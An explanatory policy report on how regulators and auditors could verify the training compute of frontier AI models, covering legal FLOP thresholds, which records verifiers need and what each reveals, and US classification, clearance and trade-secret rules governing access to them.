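# Security clearances and need-to-know access for people who verify frontier AI training compute

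## Compute verification, clearances and need-to-know

Compute verification means checking an AI developer's statement about how much computation it used to train a model. The verifier may be a government inspector, a private auditor or, in some proposals, an international inspector. Most rules measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication inside a chip. Companies closely guard the records needed to check such a statement, and governments have begun to treat those records as strategic, so somebody has to decide who may read them. Governments settled that question for military and nuclear secrets decades ago with security clearances and the need-to-know rule. How much of that system can be applied to AI is still unresolved.

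Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained its newest model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Several American laws and bills set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so by this count the model is exempt from the duties that apply above it. The developer calculates the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. To check the figure, a verifier will ask for the cluster layout and the run logs.

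The logs of the main run may not be enough, because California's definition of a frontier model, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts compute from the original run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If the developer spent another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning afterwards, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26, which puts the model over the threshold even though the statement about the main run was true. The verifier therefore also has to see what the developer did after the main run.

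The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, makes a practical case for checking compute rather than something more directly tied to the danger. Many properties of a model are hard to verify even for its developers, while outsiders can check the amount of compute, and its split between training and use, today or in the near future. Large runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide, and TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The brief also warns of a "transparency-security tradeoff", because even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information.

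### Where the number matters in law

The lowest threshold is European. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The duties for such models have applied since August 2025, and a provider that crosses the line must notify the European Commission within two weeks. A low count does not end the matter there, because the EU can also designate smaller models directly, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out in its comparison of state, European and voluntary rules up to June 2026. (CSIS, a Washington think tank, glosses FLOPs as operations per second. The thresholds count total operations, whatever the speed.)

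Three American states had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). KPMG reports that California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two laws use the same compute benchmark. Both also use annual revenue of $500 million to define "large" developers. New York exempts accredited colleges doing academic research and covers only models with some connection to the state. Neither state requires developers to hire an outside auditor. CSIS found that drafts of both bills included this requirement but lawmakers removed it, so developers only have to disclose whether they used one. Illinois, the third state, requires annual independent audits of large developers.

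Of the several bills before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes furthest into verification. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. It would set the federal threshold at 10^26 operations, again counting later training, and would let the Commerce Department raise that figure by regulation but not lower it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the targets of the bill's pre-emption clause, so passage would displace much of what the states have enacted. The bill does not appear close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported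 that House committees had cleared 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

The bill's audit duties apply to "large" and "very large" frontier developers, and a company enters either class only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A company that claims never to have crossed the threshold would therefore have no auditor under those provisions, and the audit and verification sections don't require anyone to test the claim. But a company that already has one covered model, and says its next one stayed below the threshold, would have an auditor on site. That auditor would have a right to whatever is "reasonably necessary" to judge compliance with a safety framework that must apply to every frontier model the company has. It seems fair for the auditor to ask whether a given model counts as a frontier model, though the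 bill does not spell this out.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to use that process rather than a FLOP count to determine which ones are "covered frontier models". Companies take part voluntarily and give the government access for up to thirty days before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) objects to the secrecy, but she also argues against relying on compute alone. She notes that a developer can structure its training to stay under a threshold, that better algorithms make the threshold less useful, and that low-compute training after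 the main run can change what a model does without crossing it. She would keep a compute figure as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Who might do the checking

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is the closest thing the United States has to a government AI inspector. According to CSIS, by June 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. Those evaluations cover models' capabilities and the national security implications. For compute verification, they are only a precedent for giving officials access.

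Proposed rules for private auditors are more developed. The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer (revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years) to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own safety framework. Very large developers (revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending) would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed firm that judges whether the framework itself is adequate. To get the licence, a firm would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, that its staff are technically qualified and that its assessment plan is sound.

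Neither kind of auditor focuses mainly on compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes it, proposing that auditors have access to model internals, training processes and compute allocation, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to give. To protect the most sensitive items, companies would show them on site to only part of the audit team, under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. The paper argues that companies already give financial auditors and prospective buyers access to confidential records on such terms. This shows that the arrangement can work for commercial secrets, but the comparison is weaker for national security because financial auditors do not usually handle material that a foreign intelligence service would try hard to steal.

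International inspectors for AI training compute have been proposed but do not yet exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its own government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access to them. The board also considers hardware that could attest to a run without anyone reading the logs, which would greatly reduce the need for human access. The most optimistic experts estimate that this hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, while the most pessimistic consider it impossible. For now, people have to do the checking, and they need permission to see the information involved.

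### What it takes to see classified information

Information is classified when a government formally marks it as harmful to national security if disclosed. The United States has three levels: Confidential for information whose disclosure could cause damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A company cannot classify a document by stamping it "confidential", however valuable the document is.

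Someone may read a classified document only if four conditions are met. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, contains the three that concern the person. An agency must have found the person eligible for access up to a stated level, which is what people mean by a clearance. The person must have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement with the government. The person must also have a need-to-know, which is a separate decision that he or she requires this particular document for an assigned task. The fourth condition comes from safeguarding rules, which require the person to read the document in a place the government has approved for material of that level, and on approved equipment if the document is electronic.

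A clearance alone therefore does not give its holder access to a classified file. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who follows foreign shipbuilding might, out of curiosity, ask a colleague for a copy of the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, which the colleague is working on. Her clearance may well be high enough, and she signed the agreement years ago, but the colleague must still refuse because the analyst's work does not require the benchmark. If her agency moves her to the benchmarking team, the colleague can share it with her, but she will still have to read it in an approved room.

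Need-to-know rules can also apply without a clearance. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to limit access to developers' confidential reports on incidents and catastrophic risk to staff with "a specific need to know the information", but that rule does not require a clearance. An official whose job required it could read a developer's account of stolen model weights with no background check beyond whatever the department runs on its employees generally.

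### Three reasons for withholding a training detail

A developer may refuse to show a verifier something because it is commercially valuable, or because of national security or export law. The same page of a run log may raise all three concerns, and each has its own remedy.

Commercial value is the most familiar reason for keeping compute details secret. A rival that learned how a company arranged its chips, and how close to peak speed it ran them, could save months of expensive experiments. Companies usually protect this information with a contract and limits on how the verifier handles it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could require its compliance auditor to read documents on the premises, and could forbid the auditor to copy them, remove them or take notes.

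Disclosure becomes a national security concern when it would help a hostile state steal a model or sabotage the data centre where it is trained. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. A data centre's floor plan is classified only once a government marks it as such. Until then, a clearance has no legal bearing on who reads the plan, however sensitive it may be in practice.

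Under export law, access depends on who the reader is and their nationality. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person in a San Francisco office as an export to that person's country. These restrictions can take effect abruptly. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive barring non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. De Mooy says the resulting shutdown of the company's frontier models lasted nineteen days. The directive covered use of the models, not their training records, but it is still relevant to an audit firm with foreign staff.

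A clearance addresses only the national-security reason for restricting access, and only where the information is classified. It does not entitle its holder to a company's trade secrets, and it is not an export licence. A cleared American can read a log in California without raising an export problem, but that is because American clearances go almost entirely to citizens, and citizenship removes the problem. Similarly, a strict nondisclosure agreement satisfies the developer but does not authorise anyone to read a classified annex.

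The FRONTIER Act seems inconsistent about which reasons justify restricting access. A developer may restrict its annual compliance auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For the licensed verification organisations, which see unredacted material at the very largest companies, the bill permits only protocols "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". That list omits national security, although these are presumably the companies where it matters most.

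Public American law appears to contain no general clearance regime for people who verify training compute, and none of the proposals above would create one. The audit and verification sections of the FRONTIER Act do not mention clearances, though the Commerce Department could try to add a personnel rule when it writes the licensing regulations. Brundage and colleagues rely on nondisclosure agreements and controlled access. The administration unveiled a further executive order and an accord with industry on 29 September 2026, when the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration had still not published the federal review framework in mid-October, so its contents remain uncertain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists who has access to the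 framework among the things outsiders do not know, and the framework could also contain rules on who may inspect a developer's records.

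## What a verifier needs to see, and what each item gives away

A verifier can work out how much computation a training run used in two ways. The hardware route uses the number of chips, how fast they ran and for how long. The model route uses the size of the model and the amount of data that went through it. If the developer's statement is true, the two results should roughly agree. The two routes require different records, and some of those records would harm the developer far more than others if they leaked.

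### The same run, calculated twice

Suppose a developer declares a run of 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a little under the American threshold of 10^26. It used 30,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and on average the chips achieved 40% of that. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the hardware route gives:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 = 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The model route relies on a standard approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. If the model has 10^12 parameters and the developer trained it on 1.56 × 10^13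 tokens, the result is:

6 × 10^12 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula should include only the parameters in use. The formula also leaves out part of the work of relating tokens to one another, and that part grows with the length of the text. A gap of a few per cent between the two results is no reason for suspicion.

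Someone who stole the hardware calculation would learn that the developer had a large cluster and how efficiently it ran, but nothing about the model's design. The model calculation reveals the model's size and the amount of training data, two of the decisions a rival would most like to know. The developer reports the parameter count, so to check it the verifier has to look at the architecture: how many layers the model has, how wide they are and, in a mixture of experts, how many experts each token uses.

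The weak point of the hardware route is the 40% utilisation figure. If the true utilisation was 45%, the same chips performed 1.05 × 10^26 operations and the model is over the threshold. The model crosses the threshold at 42.9%, so an error of less than three percentage points would change the legal outcome. A verifier also needs to check the peak speed, because many AI chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the developer trained in 8-bit and its 40% refers to the higher peak, the total is about 1.9 × 10^26.

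How the developer calculated its utilisation figure also matters. A common method divides the operations the model needs, calculated from its parameter and token counts, by the operations the chips could have done at peak. A verifier who accepts that figure is using the model route without seeing its inputs. To keep the hardware route independent, the verifier needs readings from counters on the chips that record how busy the arithmetic units were.

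Those counters include every operation, even repeated ones. The forward pass produces intermediate values called activations, which the backward pass needs later. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again, which is called recomputation. If a developer repeats the entire forward pass, training takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. In the example, the chips would then execute about 1.25 × 10^26 operations and the counters would show utilisation of about 53%, while the model route would still give 9.4 × 10^25.

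Both figures are correct. If a rule counts "operations" without mentioning repeated ones, an honest developer and an honest verifier can reach totals on opposite sides of the threshold. Developers can narrow the gap by recomputing only part of the forward pass, but in this example 7% extra work is enough to cross the threshold. Crashes add more repeated work, because a run restarts from its last saved copy and redoes everything it had done since.

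### The records, from chip counts to checkpoints

**Chip counts and models** show the most computation a developer could have done. At full speed, 30,000 of these chips could perform 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the count alone does not show that this developer stayed below 10^26. It would for a developer with 12,000 chips, which could not reach 10^26 in that time even at full speed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They think this could start immediately if countries allowed the visits. A rival would learn how much the company has invested and roughly what it could train next, which is useful but won't help anyone build a model.

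**The network and cluster layout** shows whether the chips could have worked together. During training, chips constantly exchange gradients (corrections to the model's parameters), which requires very fast links. Scher and Thiergart propose restricting those links. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and slow ones to everything else could still be used to answer users' questions, but not to contribute efficiently to a large training run.

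The layout does not help the verifier count operations, though. A rival could use a full plan to copy the arrangement that keeps thousands of chips busy, and a saboteur could use it to find the switches whose failure would stop the run. The verifier usually needs only the link speeds and the size of each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, in different places, might carry out a large run together, so even these details are weaker evidence than they used to be.

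**Power records** are a rough check on everything else. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The cluster then draws 42 megawatts, and the run consumes about 91 gigawatt-hours. If the meter shows half that energy, either many chips were idle or they weren't there. The electricity company has its own copy of the readings, so they are harder to falsify than the developer's files.

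But power readings are too coarse to distinguish 40% utilisation from 45%, and chips also draw power when they answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify the type of work from power use when a government is trying to hide it, though temporary access to the code might make this feasible. A rival could learn from the readings when large runs began and ended, and a saboteur could learn how much power and cooling the site depends on.

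**Scheduler and utilisation logs** are central to the hardware route. The scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to chips, and its logs record which chips worked on each job and for how long. Together with the chips' own counters, the logs provide the 90-day and 40% figures. A rival could also learn from them how often the developer's hardware fails, how well its engineers keep the chips busy and, if the job names are descriptive, which experiments the developer considers worth running.

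The logs have to cover chips that the developer says it did not use for the run. Suppose the developer owns 50,000 chips. The run in the example is 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold, and the 20,000 chips not used for it could make up that difference in about ten days at 40% utilisation. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and the developer then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. To show this, the developer has to open records of unrelated projects, and perhaps of customers' work.

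**The training configuration** is the file of settings for the run. It contains the number format and the amount of recomputation, which the verifier may need. It also helps the verifier check the token count, since a run that processes 15.6 million tokens per step for a million steps processes 1.56 × 10^13 tokens in total. But the file also contains the learning rates and the way the developer divided the model among the chips. These can take many failed experiments to get right, and a rival could use them immediately. A verifier could reasonably ask for particular lines instead of the whole file.

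**Parameter and token counts** let the verifier complete the model route. They reveal the model's size and how the developer balanced size against data, in this case 15.6 tokens per parameter. A competitor could also use them to estimate what the model costs to run. The counts are less useful for later training. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes to generating answers, at roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the model may be trained on only some of those answers. The developer's count of training tokens can miss this computation, but hardware logs include it if they cover the machines that did it.

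**Code** shows what the chips calculated, including any recomputation that isn't obvious from the settings. A verifier needs it mainly when the numbers don't match. It contains the developer's training methods in a form others can run, so a rival who obtained it would have much less to work out.

**Weights-adjacent data** is the most dangerous item. Checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saves during training, and optimizer states are the running averages that the training program keeps for each parameter. With a checkpoint, the code and the right portion of data, a verifier can repeat a short stretch of the run and check whether it produces the next checkpoint. A match is strong evidence that the declared work produced the model. But a checkpoint from late in the run is almost the finished product, and a thief could use it or continue training it. At two bytes per parameter,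 the checkpoint in the example would be about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

### What the Google case shows about cluster designs

A recent criminal case suggests how valuable cluster designs are to other people. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then began founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's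 technology.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned them because there was too little evidence of this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade-secret counts, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

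Ding received a short sentence of one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

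The counts that survived matter most for compute verification, because information qualifies as a trade secret only if its secrecy gives it economic value. Reuters reports that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. The State Department says that MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, provided seed capital in exchange for a stake in Ding's company. In October the department imposed sanctions on both and on three related firms.

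Ding's lawyer made a reasonable point, however, in telling the jury that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). The case is good evidence that people will steal cluster designs and that investors will back someone who promises to reproduce them, but much weaker evidence that a thief could build a working system from the documents. Ding also took detailed engineering material, whereas the hardware route normally needs only a chip count and a list of link speeds, which would have been of little use to him.

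### How existing frameworks sort access

Researchers have designed most frameworks for outside access around people who test what a model can do, and compute verifiers fit into them awkwardly. The nearest thing to an official-looking inventory comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, which consulted 39 experts with support from Google. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out its seven types of access:

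- querying the model and reading its outputs
- reading the model's internals, such as weights and activations
- changing those internals
- configuration, such as the standing instructions given to the model
- training and evaluation data
- the tools and outside systems connected to the model
- compute infrastructure, meaning server architecture and the specifications of hardware, networks, power and cooling

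A verifier on the hardware route would work almost entirely within the last type, while one on the model route would need access to the model's internals and training data. The list omits scheduler and utilisation logs, probably because someone testing a model's behaviour doesn't need them. A regulator would have to add these logs and adapt the rest of the list, since the taskforce considered only private evaluators and independent researchers.

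Hurel and colleagues use the Ding case as an example of "capability reconstruction", in which an adversary learns enough about a developer's process to build a similar model. Yet their risk matrix rates compute infrastructure as a low risk for capability reconstruction. The two judgements are compatible if the rating refers to a specification sheet and not to two thousand pages of designs, but the category is broad enough to include both. Anyone who uses the category for compute verification should separate specifications from detailed designs.

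*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, which the RUSI taskforce also uses. At AL1, the evaluator can query the model and see its answers, with minimal information about how it works. AL2 adds a partial view of the internals and substantial documentation. AL3 gives full access to the internals, including activations and gradients, and comprehensive information. The paper links these levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term.

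The three levels are hard to apply to compute verification because each combines access to the model with information about it. A verifier on the hardware route may need thousands of pages of logs but no access to the model, and none of the levels describes that combination. It would be a mistake to give such a verifier AL3 access merely because the logs are sensitive.

Charnock and colleagues also show how limited access can reveal more than the developer intended. At AL2, an evaluator may see log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, and can sometimes use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture. A developer that refuses to tell its compute verifier the parameter count may therefore already have revealed some of that information to its safety testers. The paper also describes how people who review several companies may unintentionally carry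 know-how from one to another, which physical searches cannot detect.

Brundage and colleagues ask how much confidence an audit can justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to audits of a company's safety and security in general, but each involves a different kind of evidence about compute.

| Level | Length of audit | Evidence about compute | Can it detect undisclosed training runs? |
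|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | The company's statements about its training processes | No |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records and samples of logs | No |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic provenance | Yes, major ones, if the accounting is adequate |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and inspections at short notice | Yes, including deliberately hidden ones, as far as the equipment allows |

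Cryptographic provenance means digital signatures tie the records to their source, so an auditor can detect later changes. Hardware attestation means the chips themselves produce evidence of what they did.

At AAL-1, the verifier in the running example would receive a signed statement that the run used 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP. At AAL-2, she could confirm that the company assigned 30,000 chips to the job for 90 days, and she could test the 40% figure against a sample of logs. She would still have to assume that the sample was representative and that the company wasn't hiding anything. She couldn't say much about the other 20,000 chips until AAL-3.

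Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but they accept that auditors at lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust. This is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a compute threshold soon. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They very loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. AAL-4 is the only level at which they expect that auditors may need security clearances.

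A check on a single threshold can be less expensive than a full audit because its scope is much narrower. But it still needs some of the evidence that the framework reserves for AAL-3, above all an account of the whole fleet.

### Choosing the least revealing evidence

Given the arithmetic, a workable rule is for the verifier to ask for the least revealing record that puts every plausible total on the same side of the threshold, and then stop. American law does not appear to require verifiers to start with less revealing records. But the FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to what is "reasonably necessary", and a verifier who can show that the less sensitive records didn't settle the question has a good argument for seeing the next one.

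How much the verifier needs to see depends mostly on how close the run is to the threshold. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which the run in the example exceeds if utilisation was above 4.3%. No competent developer would run 30,000 chips at such low utilisation for three months, so the chip count and dates are enough to show that the run exceeded the threshold. The same two facts allow any total up to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier also needs utilisation to check the American threshold. A daily average for the cluster, with the number format, may be enough. If these show that utilisation was between 38% and 42%, the main run used between 8.9 × 10^25 and 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. The verifier must still account for later training and the developer's other chips, but has no reason to see the model's architecture.

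The rule fails when the result is too close to the threshold. If the logs support only a range of 35% to 45%, the total could be from 8.2 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. The verifier then needs the model route as a second measurement, and probably the configuration and code to see how much recomputation took place. Even perfect records won't help if nobody has decided whether repeated operations count. A regulator could avoid much of this by treating any run within, say, 10% of the threshold as if it had crossed it. Some developers would take on duties they might otherwise have avoided, but they could keep their architecture private.

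Suspected falsification is harder, because the least revealing records are summaries, such as tables of daily averages, and these are also the easiest to invent. The verifier should next request evidence that the developer does not control, such as the electricity company's readings or the chip supplier's delivery records. These reveal little about the model and might expose a large discrepancy, but they will not expose a developer that ran its chips at 45% and altered the logs to show 40%.

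The verifier may have to repeat parts of the run, which requires checkpoints, code and training data. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, though they admit that such a place would be very hard to establish. Repeating part of a declared run also cannot rule out a second run somewhere else, so the verifier would need the fleet records as well. If the verifier has only a suspicion, the developer might well refuse to hand over its checkpoints. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. Under their proposal, an independent process would settle disputes over whether the refusal was fair.

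## Which secrecy rules cover a company's training details

The records that a compute verifier asks for, such as cluster layouts, checkpoints and run logs, are produced and owned by the developer. Under current US law, the government generally cannot require a clearance to read them. An agency can normally classify only information that the government owns, produced or controls, which does not include the records of a private training run. The main exceptions are nuclear information and some patent applications.

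### The ownership-or-control test

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets an official classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight listed categories. And the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage.

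Training records could fairly easily meet the last two conditions. The categories include scientific and technological matters related to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and installations. A plan showing which switches would halt a frontier training run seems to fit both. The second condition is the obstacle. The order repeats it in its definition of "information", so a purely private document falls outside the order.

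The power to demand and inspect a developer's log does not appear to give a regulator "control" of it, though a government lawyer might argue that it does. The implementing rule, *Reporting and Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information, or of its successor, to regulate access to it. No agency originated the developer's log.

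If a developer draws up the layout of its training cluster for its own use, no agency can classify the layout, even if it would be valuable to a saboteur. An agency could classify it if the developer built the cluster under a Defense Department contract that called for the layout, because the company would then have produced it for the government.

The run log is private for the same reason, but an official is more likely to obtain it. If an inspector takes a copy, her agency holds information it did not create. The order does not make clear whether the agency "owns" that copy, so a cautious developer would ask for an answer in writing. Either way, the original on the developer's servers should remain unclassified.

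The government can, however, classify its own assessment of a model, such as a report on officials' tests of whether the finished model can break into the software that runs a power grid. It can also classify an inspector's working papers. A spreadsheet used to calculate a total of 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP is a government product even if every number in it came from the company, though an official would still have to show that disclosing it could damage national security. The order also permits classification of a compilation when the combined items reveal something that none of them reveals alone. A government table of the location, size and power supply of every large American cluster might qualify, although no single company's entry would.

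Whether a private auditor's report can be classified depends on who commissioned it. A firm working for the Commerce Department produces its report for the government, while a firm that the developer hires for an annual audit does not. The licensed verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act are a less clear case, because developers would retain them and the government would license them. Under the 2009 order, an agency's licensee that produces information it believes needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. This rule covers handling, so the agency would still have to apply the ownership-or-control test.

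Developers can't use classification to keep their logs from rivals, because the order forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition. Officials also may not classify information to conceal violations of law, and they must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be classified.

An agency also cannot easily avoid the problem by clearing its verifiers. The order requires agencies to establish a need for access to classified information before they start the clearance process, and someone who will read only private run logs has no such need. An agency could assign the work to staff who already hold clearances, and Congress could write a separate vetting rule, but neither step would make the logs classified.

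### Nuclear information and secret patents

The Atomic Energy Act instead defines secrets by subject, regardless of who owns the information. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this category as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it can fall into the category as soon as someone creates it. *Security Classification of Information* (Quist, 2002) traces the category to 1946, when Congress continued the Manhattan Project's strict wartime controls.

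The Department of Energy's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, expressly allow it to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do so, in writing, and neither can delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. Before classifying new information, the department must also weigh how widely known the information already is, how much it would help someone build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit the public.

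The Atomic Energy Act gives an agency no basis for classifying ordinary training records. A dangerous model's run log may contain nothing about nuclear weapons, and under the Act's rules mathematics and engineering are presumed unclassified. Restricted Data could still turn up in unusual cases, for example if a developer trains a model for a weapons laboratory and a verifier samples the training data to check the token count. The verifier would then need a clearance because of the subject of the text, regardless of how much computation the training used.

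In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which these regulations expire on 13 July 2031 unless the department extends them. It promised to withdraw the change if it received significant objections, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* recorded an amendment in July 2026, which suggests that the end date took effect. The Act itself would remain in force if the regulations expired.

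The government can also order a private invention kept secret when someone tries to patent it. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner must order the invention kept secret, even if the government has no property interest in it. An order lasts up to a year, or longer in wartime or a national emergency, and the commissioner can renew it. The owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. In 2015, two inventors who had sued over a secrecy order settled for $63,000.

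A developer that applies to patent its network design might no longer be able to show the design freely to a verifier if the patent office puts the application under a secrecy order. Developers that keep their methods as trade secrets avoid this risk because they never file an application. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of order. One is mainly meant to prevent unlawful exports, another requires people to handle the technical data like any other classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases. A developer under an order can petition for permission to disclose, and the relevant defence agency decides. The office expects only about 20 petitions a year to disclose an invention or modify an order.

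The legality of secrecy orders on purely private inventions is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) counted 21 new orders of this kind in fiscal 2013 and thought them vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but knew of none that had been brought in court. The orders are therefore weak evidence that judges would accept a broader scheme for AI.

### What officials may do with unclassified records

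The Trade Secrets Act is the main protection for an unclassified run log that a developer gives to a federal agency. Under the Act, federal officers and employees commit a crime if they reveal, without legal authority, a company's trade secrets that they learned through their work. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must also lose their jobs. The Act also covers information about a company's processes, operations and apparatus, which is broad enough to include run logs and cluster layouts.

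The Trade Secrets Act does not apply to state officials or to an auditor whom the developer hires. For them, developers have to rely on contracts and the general law against stealing trade secrets, under which a jury convicted Linwei Ding. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue an agency directly under the Act but can ask a court to review the agency's decision to release its information.

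A journalist or a rival company might request a developer's training log under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer would be wise to get that assurance before sharing the log.

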